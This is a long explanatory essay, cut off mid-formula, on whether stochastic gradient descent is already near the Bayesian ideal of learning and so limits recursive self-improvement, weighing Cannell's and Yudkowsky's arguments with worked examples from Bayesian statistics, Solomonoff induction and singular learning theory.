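# Are learning algorithms already near their limit, and would that bound recursive self-improvement?

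## What is claimed, and who claims it?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve the methods that produce their successors, so that each generation is better at producing the next. How far this could go depends partly on how much present methods can be improved, and some writers think the answer is not much. They think stochastic gradient descent, the simple procedure by which modern AI systems learn, is already close to the best possible way of learning from evidence, so an AI that rewrote its own learning algorithm would gain little. Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in deep learning and graphics programming, made this case in posts and comments in April and May 2023. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that even the human brain falls far short of what is possible.

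### How a network learns

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters or more. It takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. A second function, the loss, measures how bad the predictions are. For language models this is normally the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of zero, and confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

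Training means changing the parameters until the loss is low. The gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, and each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone rose a little. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; B)

Here θₜ stands for all the parameters after t steps, L(θₜ; B) for the loss on a small random batch B of examples, ∇ for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The computer draws a batch, computes the gradient and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Adam, a widely used variant, keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter. SGD and Adam are update rules, or optimisers. The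 learning algorithm is the whole procedure around them, including the network's architecture, the objective and the training schedule. Engineers measure the computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication.

Bayesian inference is an older and more abstract account of learning. It starts from a prior, which gives every hypothesis a weight before any data come in. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. The new weights are called the posterior. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and each possibility starts with a weight of 1/2. After three heads in a row, the fair coin has a weight of 1/9 and the two-headed coin has 8/9. SGD keeps a single setting of a neural network's parameters, rather than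 a weight for every hypothesis, and adjusts it in small steps. Much of the dispute is over whether those adjustments amount to anything like Bayes' rule.

### The explosion and the ceiling

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic description of recursive self-improvement in 1965, in a passage that Toby Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly, to include AI that only helps human engineers and feedback loops whose gains soon diminish. He also notes that growth that looks explosive may be the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as capability nears some conceptual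 or practical limit. If that limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, there is still a real explosion before growth flattens. The claim that learning algorithms are already close to the best possible implies a low limit for this one ingredient of AI progress.

According to a later summary, Yudkowsky argued in his December 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when applied to itself, and that progress at a human pace was very unlikely. "Foom" became slang for a very fast intelligence explosion.

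*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) gives his reasons for expecting plenty of room for improvement. It is a dialogue that opens in 1988 with a character called Eliezer talking to an imaginary version of the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec forecasts human-level AI for about 2010, when he expects supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power, 10 trillion operations per second. Eliezer replies that the computing power needed depends on how much the builders know, and that builders who knew enough could match a human mind with fewer operations than a brain usefully performs. He says the brain's software is not 100% or 10% efficient compared with the theoretical maximum, "nor 1% efficient".

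Two of Yudkowsky's reasons concern the style of computation. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain must do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. Neurons are also noisy, and precise components can imitate noisy ones more efficiently than noisy ones can imitate precise ones. The 1% figure leaves out both advantages, which would come on top of it. He bases the figure on a judgement about biology. He estimates that brains use about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic limit requires, even though evolution has had far longer to refine neurons than to refine general intelligence. He therefore expects the brain's software, which is younger, to be wasteful too.

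Yudkowsky gives no calculation for the 1%. He defends it as the kind of guess that experience teaches one to trust, and he would find it bizarre if evolution had happened to hit on the most efficient algorithm. That is a fair prior, but it is not an estimate of how much a better learning algorithm would gain. The half-a-million figure concerns heat, and a brain could waste energy at every synapse while running an excellent algorithm.

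### Cannell's argument

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell considered these claims crucial. If brains are not inefficient in hardware and software, he wrote, "there is little to no room for recursive self improvement". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), published a few days later, gives the argument at length. He explained the part about SGD in comments under *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), a post by a computer scientist who writes as OneManyNone. The combined argument is as follows.

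1. Intelligence is approximate Bayesian inference. An agent can steer the future only by predicting what its actions will bring about, and for that it must learn a model of the world from observations. The ideal is Solomonoff induction, which applies Bayes' rule to every possible computer program as a hypothesis and favours the short ones. No computer can carry it out, so every real learner approximates it.
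2. Neural networks trained by SGD are such an approximation. A network can represent any circuit, so a move to some other universal representation would gain a constant factor at most, and among the methods that converge towards Bayesian inference SGD is hard to beat.
3. Corrections that would bring SGD closer to the ideal do not repay their computing cost. Researchers have published an endless stream of cleverer optimisers that need fewer steps in theory, and almost none that finish sooner by the clock. What survived is Adam, a crude but cheap correction.
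4. Evolution and engineers found the same solution. Evolution arrived at similar designs in several distant lineages over hundreds of millions of years, and deep-learning researchers rediscovered them.
5. A sudden gain of many orders of magnitude in software efficiency is therefore unlikely. It would need a radically different design, still fully general, in some isolated region that both searches missed, and it would have to run well on chips that manufacturers increasingly tailor to the present design.

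To get from efficiency to a bound on an explosion, Cannell used a rough formula. He measured the power of an intelligence, I, by how much information its possible actions now carry about the observable future, and wrote in effect:

I = min(s × h × E, s × p × M)

In this formula, s is intelligence per FLOP, h is FLOPs per joule, E is the energy available, p is FLOPs per dollar and M is the money. An explosion needs a jump of many orders of magnitude somewhere in these products. New chips take months or years, and nobody can rent or steal a supercomputer far larger than any that exists, so within days or weeks nearly all of the jump would have to come from s. Premises 1 to 4 are the argument that s cannot jump. He also estimated how long each round of retraining would take on all the world's high-end chips.

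Some premises are better supported than others. Cannell supported premise 3 with an observation about a research field, and experiments can check it. Premise 4 relies on an analogy with video games, where programmers soon reached the limits of each new console, and no one will run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600. The underlying idea is the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot improve in one respect without getting worse in another. Fields start far from this frontier and approach it as they mature. The console analogy shows how quickly software can catch up with hardware, but not how mature machine learning is.

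Cannell's first post commends the work of Quintin Pope, another critic of Yudkowsky, who reached a similar view by looking at which methods have succeeded. Pope argues that the most powerful and scalable learning processes are simple and general. Engineers developed the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, for language, but it also handles images, audio and games with almost no modification. He argues that deep-learning systems have gained more from larger models and more data than from clever redesign, and that size is probably also the main difference between human brains and those of other primates. Pope also notes that the engineers were looking for whatever did well at language, not trying to copy the brain, yet they ended up with a brain-like system that learns mostly by prediction, with a little reinforcement. From this he infers that few learning processes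 can build powerful minds.

Convergence of this kind is good evidence that a design works and that a search can find it, but weaker evidence that the design is optimal. Evolution had to build with slow and noisy cells, engineers build for hardware that favours large matrix multiplications, and each may have stopped at the best design it could reach. One commenter under Cannell's follow-up made a related objection, that any argument that AI cannot far surpass humans should also rule out humans having far surpassed other animals, which they did. Cannell answered that human brains are scaled-up primate brains with a longer childhood, perhaps ten times the training computation in all, and that the leap came from language and culture, a transition that happens only once. This answer defends premise 4, but it also implies that a species gained enormously in power while its learning algorithm stayed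 much the same.

Cannell called a fast explosion "possible but unlikely". By foom he meant a system that becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours, going for example from the ability of one human to that of a civilisation. In a footnote he said he had found potential for "perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there" (OOM is short for order of magnitude), though he thought much of it was necessary just to reach powerful AI. He saw some room for improvement in optimisers, but nothing like a new category of algorithm. He expected AI to surpass humans, but in step with computation. When a commenter described companies running many copies of an AI researcher that build ever better successors, Cannell replied that this part of the comment sounded almost like something he would write. He disagreed with the commenter's next claim, that large training runs would become infrequent.

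### A limit on inference

OneManyNone argues for a different kind of limit, and the argument does not depend on SGD being close to it. It responds to an old remark by Yudkowsky that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. OneManyNone first points out that any body of data limits what can be inferred from it. If someone has three siblings, and the first is male and the second female, no intelligence, however great, can work out the sex of the third. This limit, the "maximum inference", holds even for a learner with unlimited time.

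A learner with limited time may learn far less than its data would allow in principle. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through a list of cities, but trying every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the age of the universe, and no known method is guaranteed to find the exact answer quickly for every map. Discovering gravity from pictures must likewise take some minimum number of steps. If a system seemed to skip steps, either it already knew something or the supposed minimum was too high. A learner can avoid those steps only by using stored knowledge, either from earlier training or from inductive bias (a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others), and that knowledge has to come from somewhere too. OneManyNone concludes that training will always be slow at the start, but says explicitly that superintelligence is possible.

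The existence of some limit is hard to dispute, but its location is less clear. OneManyNone concedes that the comparison with route-finding is loose and that discovering gravity might take few steps. In the comments, OneManyNone also denies that language models are "remotely efficient" and would not be surprised to find humans either near the maximum for learning from data or far from it. A commenter objected that multiplication has a theoretical speed limit too, yet the whole of humanity would still lose a multiplication contest to a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981.

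### Three yardsticks

Another reader of the post said that approximate solutions are often good enough, and wondered whether someone might yet discover an efficient approximation to Solomonoff induction. Cannell replied that SGD on neural networks already is one, and that the corrections separating it from full Bayesian inference quickly become less useful per operation.

When a commenter asked Cannell to defend this, he cited the many optimisers that had failed to beat Adam. The commenter replied that SGD's success against its competitors does not show that it comes close to Bayesian inference. They also argued about whether networks are universal in the required sense. The commenter noted that a transformer has finite capacity, so it cannot even learn to add one to a binary number of any length, whereas Solomonoff induction has no such restriction. When the commenter later restated the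 claim as one about a small "gap", Cannell said that it depends on whether the gap is measured in inference per unit of data or per unit of computation. He wrote that a more elaborate optimiser may well learn faster per step, but that the gain has to justify the extra computation. He added, "if you are data starved, then that obviously changes things".

So the commenter and Cannell could both be right. The commenter was measuring how far SGD is from the posterior, which depends on how much a learner extracts from each example, while Cannell was comparing SGD with its rivals given equal compute. His formula for intelligence similarly includes operations, energy and money but not data.

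Comparing the claims in this dispute requires three measures of learning efficiency. Learning per example is what a learner gets from a given body of data, however long it computes. Learning per FLOP is what it gets from a given amount of computation, however much data it reads. Learning per joule also depends on the hardware, because the same algorithm uses more energy on a worse chip. The first two measures can differ widely, as Cannell's rough figures from 2023 illustrate. He estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁵ FLOPs over some thirty years, and guessed that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about the same. But at ten tokens of thought per second, a person gets through only about 10 billion tokens in those years, and GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as many. Even so, GPT-4 lacked much of a human expert's ability to reason in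 new situations. Yudkowsky's 1% refers to learning per FLOP, and his half a million to learning per joule.

Each premise needs its own test. The first depends on the exact sense in which the posterior is the best possible update, and on what that claim assumes about the prior. Testing the second means examining what gradient training converges to and whether any method that uses little compute can, in general, come close to the ideal, which would also show where OneManyNone's minimum number of steps might lie. Comparisons of optimisers at equal compute bear directly on the third. Cannell's exception for data-starved learners matters more as fresh text runs short, so it is important to know how much more a better algorithm could learn from the same data. That comparison also bears on the fourth premise, because if brains learn far more per example than networks do, evolution and engineers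 did not find quite the same solution. Physics governs the per-joule scale and the hardware terms in Cannell's formula. His conclusion could fail even if every premise held, because a self-improving system might gain from better data, better architectures or more copies while its update rule stayed the same. The few orders of magnitude he allowed could also be a great deal if they came within a year.

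## In what sense is the Bayesian posterior the best possible update?

Cannell starts from the idea that intelligence is approximate Bayesian inference, which makes the posterior the ideal that every real learner falls short of. A short proof shows that the posterior is ideal in a precise sense, but only for learning per example. The proof takes the prior as given and does not account for how much computation the posterior requires, which can be enormous.

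### The proof

Let w(h) be the prior weight of a hypothesis h. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior weight:

w(h | data) = w(h) P(data | h) / Σ w(g) P(data | g)

The sum runs over every hypothesis g. To predict the next outcome x, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, using the posterior weights:

p(x) = Σ w(h | data) P(x | h, data)

This average is the posterior predictive distribution. In the earlier example, three heads in a row left a weight of 1/9 on the fair coin and 8/9 on the two-headed one, so the predictive probability of another head is 1/9 × 1/2 + 8/9 × 1 = 17/18.

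Now suppose that a random process picks the true hypothesis with exactly the probabilities in the prior, and that the true hypothesis then generates the data. Given the data, the next outcome is x with probability p(x). A learner that announces some other probabilities q(x) has an expected log loss, in bits, of

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of p. It measures the randomness that remains after the data, and nothing the learner does can change it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p, the average number of extra bits that a forecaster loses by using q when the right probabilities are p. It can never be negative, because ln u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Putting u = q(x)/p(x) gives

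Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] ≥ Σ p(x) [1 − q(x)/p(x)] = 1 − Σ q(x) ≥ 0

and the divergence is zero only if q(x) = p(x) for every outcome. The posterior predictive therefore has the lowest expected log loss that any learner can reach on that data. An AI searching for a better update rule under these conditions would find nothing, however intelligent it was.

The proof depends heavily on the condition that a random process picked the true hypothesis according to the prior. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) points out that people who use Bayes' rule seldom assume this. Their prior usually just expresses a belief, and the proof then gives the best prediction according to that belief.

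### Ten flips and a hundred

A coin of unknown bias shows how much exact Bayesian inference can be worth. Let θ be the probability of heads, and let the prior be uniform, so that every value between 0 and 1 starts out equally plausible. Averaging over θ, the probability of a particular sequence with s heads and f tails is

∫ θˢ (1 − θ)ᶠ dθ = s! f! / (s + f + 1)!

The predictive probability of heads is this expression for the sequence with one more head, divided by the expression for the sequence so far. The result is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), Laplace's rule of succession, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) derives the same way.

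After 8 heads in 10 flips, the Bayesian predicts heads with probability 9/12, or 0.75. A maximum-likelihood learner, which picks the single bias that makes the data most probable, predicts 0.80. Its expected extra loss on the next flip, compared with the Bayesian's, is the divergence between the two predictions, about 0.011 bits. The flip has 0.81 bits of unavoidable entropy, so the extra loss is a little over 1% of the total. After 80 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian predicts 0.794 and the extra loss falls to about 0.0002 bits. After a single head, the maximum-likelihood learner assigns probability 1 to heads on the next flip, so its expected loss is infinite.

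Exact Bayesian inference therefore matters most when data are scarce, which fits Cannell's exception for data-starved learners. Whether data are scarce depends on how much there is to learn. A hundred coin flips are plenty for estimating one unknown number, but a model with billions of parameters may have only a few relevant examples of many of the things it could learn.

### What a better prior is worth

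Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. He took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, counted 1,826,213 past sunrises and got a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the sun would fail to rise the next day. He added that this was only right for someone who knew nothing else about the sun. Critics later applied the rule to human lives, where it gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of surviving another year and an eighty-year-old man a better chance, 81/82. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the prior is bad because it leaves out nearly everything people know about ageing.

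A second theorem puts a price on a bad prior. The probability that a Bayesian gives to a whole sequence of outcomes is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to it. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so it is at least w(t) times the probability under the true hypothesis t. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

total log loss of the Bayesian ≤ total log loss of t + log₂ [1 / w(t)]

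This is a regret bound, a limit on how much worse a learner can do than one given the answer at the start. The same limit holds for every sequence of outcomes, however long. The learner's excess loss can reach 100 bits if the truth has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but only 10 bits if the weight is 2⁻¹⁰. Legg and colleagues state a closely related bound on the expected distance between the predicted and the true probabilities, and they consider its logarithmic form impossible to improve. In their comparison, a learner working alone makes no more error than the number of bits a teacher would need to tell it the truth.

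Suppose a machine prints the same pattern of 100 binary digits over and over. A Bayesian who considers all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns equally likely loses one bit on each of the first 100 digits and nothing afterwards. One who knows that the pattern comes from a catalogue of 1,024 loses 10 bits in total. Both follow Bayes' rule perfectly, so the difference comes from their priors. The proof of optimality compares learners that share a prior, so it doesn't rule out improvement from a better one. In a neural network, the inductive bias acts as the prior, and engineers can change it by changing the architecture while keeping the same optimiser.

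Earlier experience can also supply a better prior, because the posterior from one body of data can serve as the prior for the next. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* illustrates this with an environment that repeats one complex image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on total error is on the order of a million before the image first appears, but after one showing the bound on all future error is a small constant, because the learner only has to learn that the image repeats.

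Prior weights must add up to one, however, so giving more weight to one hypothesis means giving less to others. One prior can be better than another only by suiting the world the learner is actually in. Still, a learner can consider many more hypotheses without needing much more data, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of their number. Spreading the same weight over a thousand times as many hypotheses adds only about 10 bits to the bound.

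The guarantee is much weaker for a learner that keeps one hypothesis, as a trained network keeps one setting of its parameters. Legg and colleagues compare Bayesian averaging with always predicting from the single most probable hypothesis under the posterior. If the true hypothesis had a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰, the bound on total error is about 7 for the average and about 21,500 for the single hypothesis. The larger bound describes contrived worst cases, and the actual error is far smaller in many important cases. Still, a method can find the most probable hypothesis every time and lack the stronger guarantee that comes with averaging over the posterior.

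### A prior for everything

Solomonoff induction is an attempt to settle the choice of prior for good by favoring short programs. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed general-purpose computer. A thousand nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A typical random number of a thousand digits has high complexity because no program much shorter than the number itself can print it.

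A hypothesis of complexity K gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Equivalently, the prior probability of the data seen so far is the chance that a general-purpose computer, given an endless string of coin flips as its program, produces output that begins with that data. Any particular short program is much more likely to turn up by chance than any particular long one, so the shortest programs that produce the data contribute most of this probability.

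Putting these weights into the regret bound gives Solomonoff's guarantee. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a form in which the excess log loss compared with any other machine is less than the length of the program that simulates that machine. If 1,000 bits of code can reproduce another machine's predictions, Solomonoff induction's total log loss will exceed that machine's by less than 1,000 bits, on any data. A specialized machine can still do better. For example, one that predicts only zeros will have a lower loss on an endless run of zeros, but never by more than a fixed amount.

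The prior is less universal than it sounds, because complexity depends on the choice of reference computer. For any string, someone could design a general-purpose computer on which that string has complexity 1. A string's complexities on any two such computers differ by at most the length of a program that translates from one to the other. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* treats the problem as mostly philosophical, since translators between natural machines should be short, but it concedes that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". A fixed difference of some thousands of bits becomes negligible over a trillion observations, but it can dominate the predictions over a hundred, when the prior matters most. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* also reports an earlier proof that some predictors with non-Solomonoff priors have the same optimality properties, so the guarantee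 does not single out one ideal learner.

More memory or a faster machine would not make the procedure computable, because a program that has not yet printed the data may do so later or may run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that the predictor is only "limit computable", meaning that an algorithm exists whose answers eventually converge to the right probability but need not get closer at each step. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) likens such an algorithm to one that a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. The user cannot tell how good that answer is. Solomonoff thought his method could still serve as a "gold standard". It can show what an ideal learner would aim for, but it gives no general way to measure how close a given algorithm comes to that ideal.

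Legg and colleagues prove that the difficulty would remain for any other universal method. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which each term is the opposite of the predictor's prediction. This sequence is computable and hardly more complex than the predictor, yet the predictor gets every term wrong. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. So no short algorithm can learn everything, and in principle there is always a more complex predictor that can learn more. This is evidence against a fixed ceiling, but not very strong evidence, because the proof uses sequences built to defeat one particular predictor, and the world may contain few of them. Legg and colleagues also show that very simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences.

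Full Bayesian inference is equivalent to Solomonoff induction only if it uses a universal prior of this kind, though Cannell, in his exchange with the commenter, called the two equivalent and thought this fairly obvious. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines Bayesian mixtures for a general set of prior weights, and Solomonoff's mixture is the special case where the weights are 2⁻ᴷ. The learner with a uniform prior over coin biases is fully Bayesian, but its hypotheses are not programs. If the coin alternates between heads and tails forever, this learner keeps predicting about 50% and losing about one bit per flip, because none of its hypotheses contains a pattern. Solomonoff induction would pick up the alternation quickly.

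Saying that a learning algorithm is close to some Bayesian posterior is a much weaker claim than saying it is close to Solomonoff's. According to *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the established position among Bayesians is that inductive reasoning is justified only relative to the reasoner's assumptions, and that there is no universal prior or universal learning method. Solomonoff's advocates hope to get around this by assuming only that the world is computable.

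### When every hypothesis is false

The alternating coin is an example of misspecification, where the true process lies outside the learner's set of hypotheses. Misspecification is normal in science and engineering, and the optimality proof does not cover it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates the danger with a small example. A learner believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal prior weights, but the coin is fair. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, so an ideal learner would stay undecided. Yet each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 flips, there is a probability of at least 0.32 that chance alone has driven the weight of one hypothesis below about 2⁻⁵⁰, leaving the learner practically certain of the other, which is also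 false.

Learning makes the Bayesian's predictions worse here. A forecast of 80% for a fair coin loses 1.32 bits per flip on average. Someone who ignored the data and kept equal weights on the hypotheses would forecast 50% and lose 1 bit per flip, the lowest possible loss. The regret bound still holds because it compares the Bayesian only with the available hypotheses, each of which also loses 1.32 bits per flip.

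Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment is more realistic. They generated data in which an outcome depended on four input variables plus noise, and gave a Bayesian learner a family of linear models with up to 50 inputs. The models assumed equal noise everywhere, but about half the data points were exactly zero with no noise, and the rest were noisier than average. The family still contained a model with the correct four-variable formula, which had substantial prior weight. Standard Bayesian inference nevertheless shifted weight to needlessly complex models. Over roughly the first hundred observations, the learner's average squared error was about three times that of the best model in the family. It recovered only with much larger samples, and needed even more data when the family had 100 inputs.

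The log loss over those observations was excellent, even lower than the best single model's. Averaging many bad models had produced a distribution unlike any of them, which gave good probabilities to the outcomes even though its central forecast was poor. Legg and colleagues show that when the truth is among the hypotheses, the Bayesian guarantee also limits the excess loss under any bounded measure, which limits this conflict. But a learner can be close to ideal in log loss and still be bad at the task people wanted it for if the truth is not among its hypotheses.

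The repair is a small change to Bayes' rule itself:

w(h | data) ∝ w(h) P(data | h)^η

The exponent η sets how strongly the data count against the prior. At 1 the update is the ordinary Bayesian rule, and at 0 the data have no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η by checking how well different values would have predicted each new observation from the earlier ones. In one version of the experiment, it chose a value of about 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes on the misspecified data and was competitive with it when the model was correct. Learning η in the usual Bayesian way failed.

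Another of their results shows the effect of the prior alone. The model was correct, and only the sizes of the true coefficients could differ from what the prior predicted. When the coefficients were drawn from the prior, standard Bayes did at least as well as any other method, as the proof requires. When their variance was a thousand times smaller than the prior implied, SafeBayes did much better, so a poor prior can make standard Bayes worse than another update rule even when the model is correct.

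These cases show that another update can sometimes beat Bayes' rule from the same starting point, but it is less certain how often this happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data evilly chosen and say the effect needs further study on real data. They also consider standard Bayes perfectly good for anyone who cares only about log loss, the usual training objective for language models.

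### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to cast doubt on whether a good general learner is possible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes two of them. Wolpert and Schaffer each proved that all learners have the same accuracy on unseen examples, 50%, when averaged over every possible way of sorting examples into two classes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proved that for every learner there is a task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly.

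The averaging theorem is less of a threat if we treat its average as a prior. Giving every possible labelling the same weight amounts to assuming that a separate fair coin flip decides each label. The labels already seen then carry no information about the others, so Bayesian inference, though still optimal, leaves the exact posterior predictive probability of an unseen label at 50%.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data compress a great deal, unlike almost all possible datasets. At most about one possible dataset in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can be shortened by k bits. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables on unrelated subjects, and rejected with extreme confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random. They also rearranged tables of advertising clicks and flight delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. These networks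 still generalised well enough for them to prove meaningful limits on the networks' error. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, assigned much higher probabilities to number sequences with simple descriptions, and even untrained networks of the same type favoured such sequences to some degree.

One learner with a taste for simplicity can therefore do well across many fields, which supports the view that evolution and engineers could both have found something general. How close that taste is to the best one remains open. A formula that Goldblum and colleagues use gives an idea of what is at stake. With probability at least 1 − δ,

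error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where K is now the number of bits needed to describe the solution the learner found and n is the number of examples. For a fixed gap between the two errors, n grows almost in proportion to K. A learner whose built-in language described the world's regularities in half as many bits would need about half as many examples for the same guarantee. Actual learning may be much faster than the guarantee, so this is only a rough guide to what a better inductive bias would gain.

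### Choosing the data

All of these results take the data as given. Legg and colleagues' bound holds for any sequence of inputs, so it doesn't help a learner decide which inputs to look at. That decision can matter more than the update rule. Suppose a learner must find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 by asking whether it is greater than some chosen value. A learner that halves the remaining possibilities with each question needs 10 questions. A learner that picks the values at random needs about 1,500 on average to be sure of the number. Both can apply Bayes' rule perfectly to every answer. In such a case, a self-improving system that learned to ask better questions or run better experiments could learn 150 times as much per example with its update rule unchanged.

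## Does gradient training approximate the posterior?

Cannell's second premise is that SGD comes close to the Bayesian ideal. For a neural network, that ideal depends on an implicit prior. Training starts from random parameters, which produce some functions far more often than others. These frequencies amount to a prior over functions, and discarding every function that contradicts the training data turns it into a posterior.

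SGD could match a posterior in two senses. A single, very long run might visit each region of parameter space roughly in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Or, if the same network were trained many times from different random starts, the fraction of runs that learn a particular function might equal that function's posterior probability.

Either way, one training run gives a single draw, while a Bayesian averages over the whole posterior. In the example of the coin of unknown bias, after 8 heads in 10 flips, the maximum-likelihood learner's expected loss on the next flip is 0.011 bits higher than the Bayesian's. For a learner that predicts with one bias drawn at random from the exact posterior, it is 0.064 bits higher than the Bayesian's. So a learner that samples the posterior perfectly can still predict worse than one that ignores the prior, unless it averages several draws.

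### Bouncing around a minimum

Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training so that the parameters settle. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) examines what happens if the rate stays constant. SGD then moves toward a minimum of the loss and keeps bouncing around near it, because each random batch gives a slightly different gradient. The paper shows how to tune this bouncing so that it approximates the posterior.

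They defined the loss L so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)), where N is the number of training examples. The most probable setting is then at the minimum. They made four assumptions about the area around it: the noise in the gradient follows a bell curve, its size and shape are the same throughout the area, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss is a smooth bowl. SGD then behaves as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a particle on a spring that random collisions knock about. For a single parameter, measured from the minimum, the equation is

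dθ = −ηaθ dt + η√(c/b) dW

Here η is the learning rate, a is the curvature of the bowl, c is the variance of the gradient from one example to another, b is the batch size and dW is a random kick. The first term pulls the parameter back and the second knocks it away. In the long run its position follows a bell curve with variance ηc/(2ab). The posterior is also a bell curve near the minimum, with variance 1/(Na). The two match when

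η = 2b/(Nc)

A higher rate makes SGD wander more widely than the posterior, and a lower one keeps it too close to the minimum.

With many parameters, the best single learning rate has the same form, with the average noise variance across all parameters in place of c. But if the noise variance differs between parameters, no single rate can make SGD's variance match the posterior's for all of them. Suppose there are two parameters, one with nine times the noise variance of the other. In the simplest case, where the bowl's axes line up with the parameters, SGD's variance at the best rate is 1.8 times the posterior's for the noisy parameter and a fifth of the posterior's for the quiet one.

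Mandt and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, SGD can sample the posterior exactly if a matrix built from the inverse of the noise covariance replaces the learning rate. For a model with a billion parameters, that matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. A smaller version keeps only one number per parameter, inversely proportional to that parameter's noise variance. Adagrad and RMSprop, two relatives of Adam, make a similar correction using the square root of the variance. Momentum changes the overall width of the distribution that SGD samples, but not its shape.

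The predictions fitted well in linear regression on wine-quality data, but deep networks are a harder case. The theorem describes how SGD could be tuned, whereas engineers usually shrink the learning rate during training, which shrinks the distribution until it is close to a single point. Mandt and colleagues also say their assumptions often fail early in training, when SGD is still searching for a minimum. Most of the fall in the loss happens in this phase.

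Exact sampling is also slow. Mandt and colleagues argue that a sampler driven by random batches can produce at most one effectively independent draw from the posterior per pass through the data. So a learner that reads each example only once could not collect enough draws to average, even if every other condition held.

### Flat valleys

The weakest assumption for neural networks is the bowl. Different parameter settings often compute the same function, so the lowest points of the loss form flat valleys, along which the parameters can move without any effect. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, deals with this case. It measures the volume V(ε) of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

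V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the learning coefficient. If the loss is θ², the settings within 0.0001 of the minimum cover an interval 0.02 wide, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is θ⁴, which is much flatter at the bottom, they cover an interval 0.2 wide, and λ is 1/4. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and flat directions make it smaller.

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), with n examples, the expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum is about λ/n, and the posterior concentrates on solutions with a small λ. In this theory, a solution is simple if its λ is small, however many parameters the network has. But *Math for AI safety* also says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to SGD.

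Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to connect the two. They started from the observation that late in training a network's parameters drift more slowly than an ordinary random walk would. Particles diffusing through porous rock do the same, because dead ends and narrow passages hold them up. They treated SGD as this kind of diffusion, with λ describing the shape of the pores. In a region where λ is roughly constant, the long-run distribution over parameters comes out as

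p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/D) = P(data | θ)^(1/(nD))

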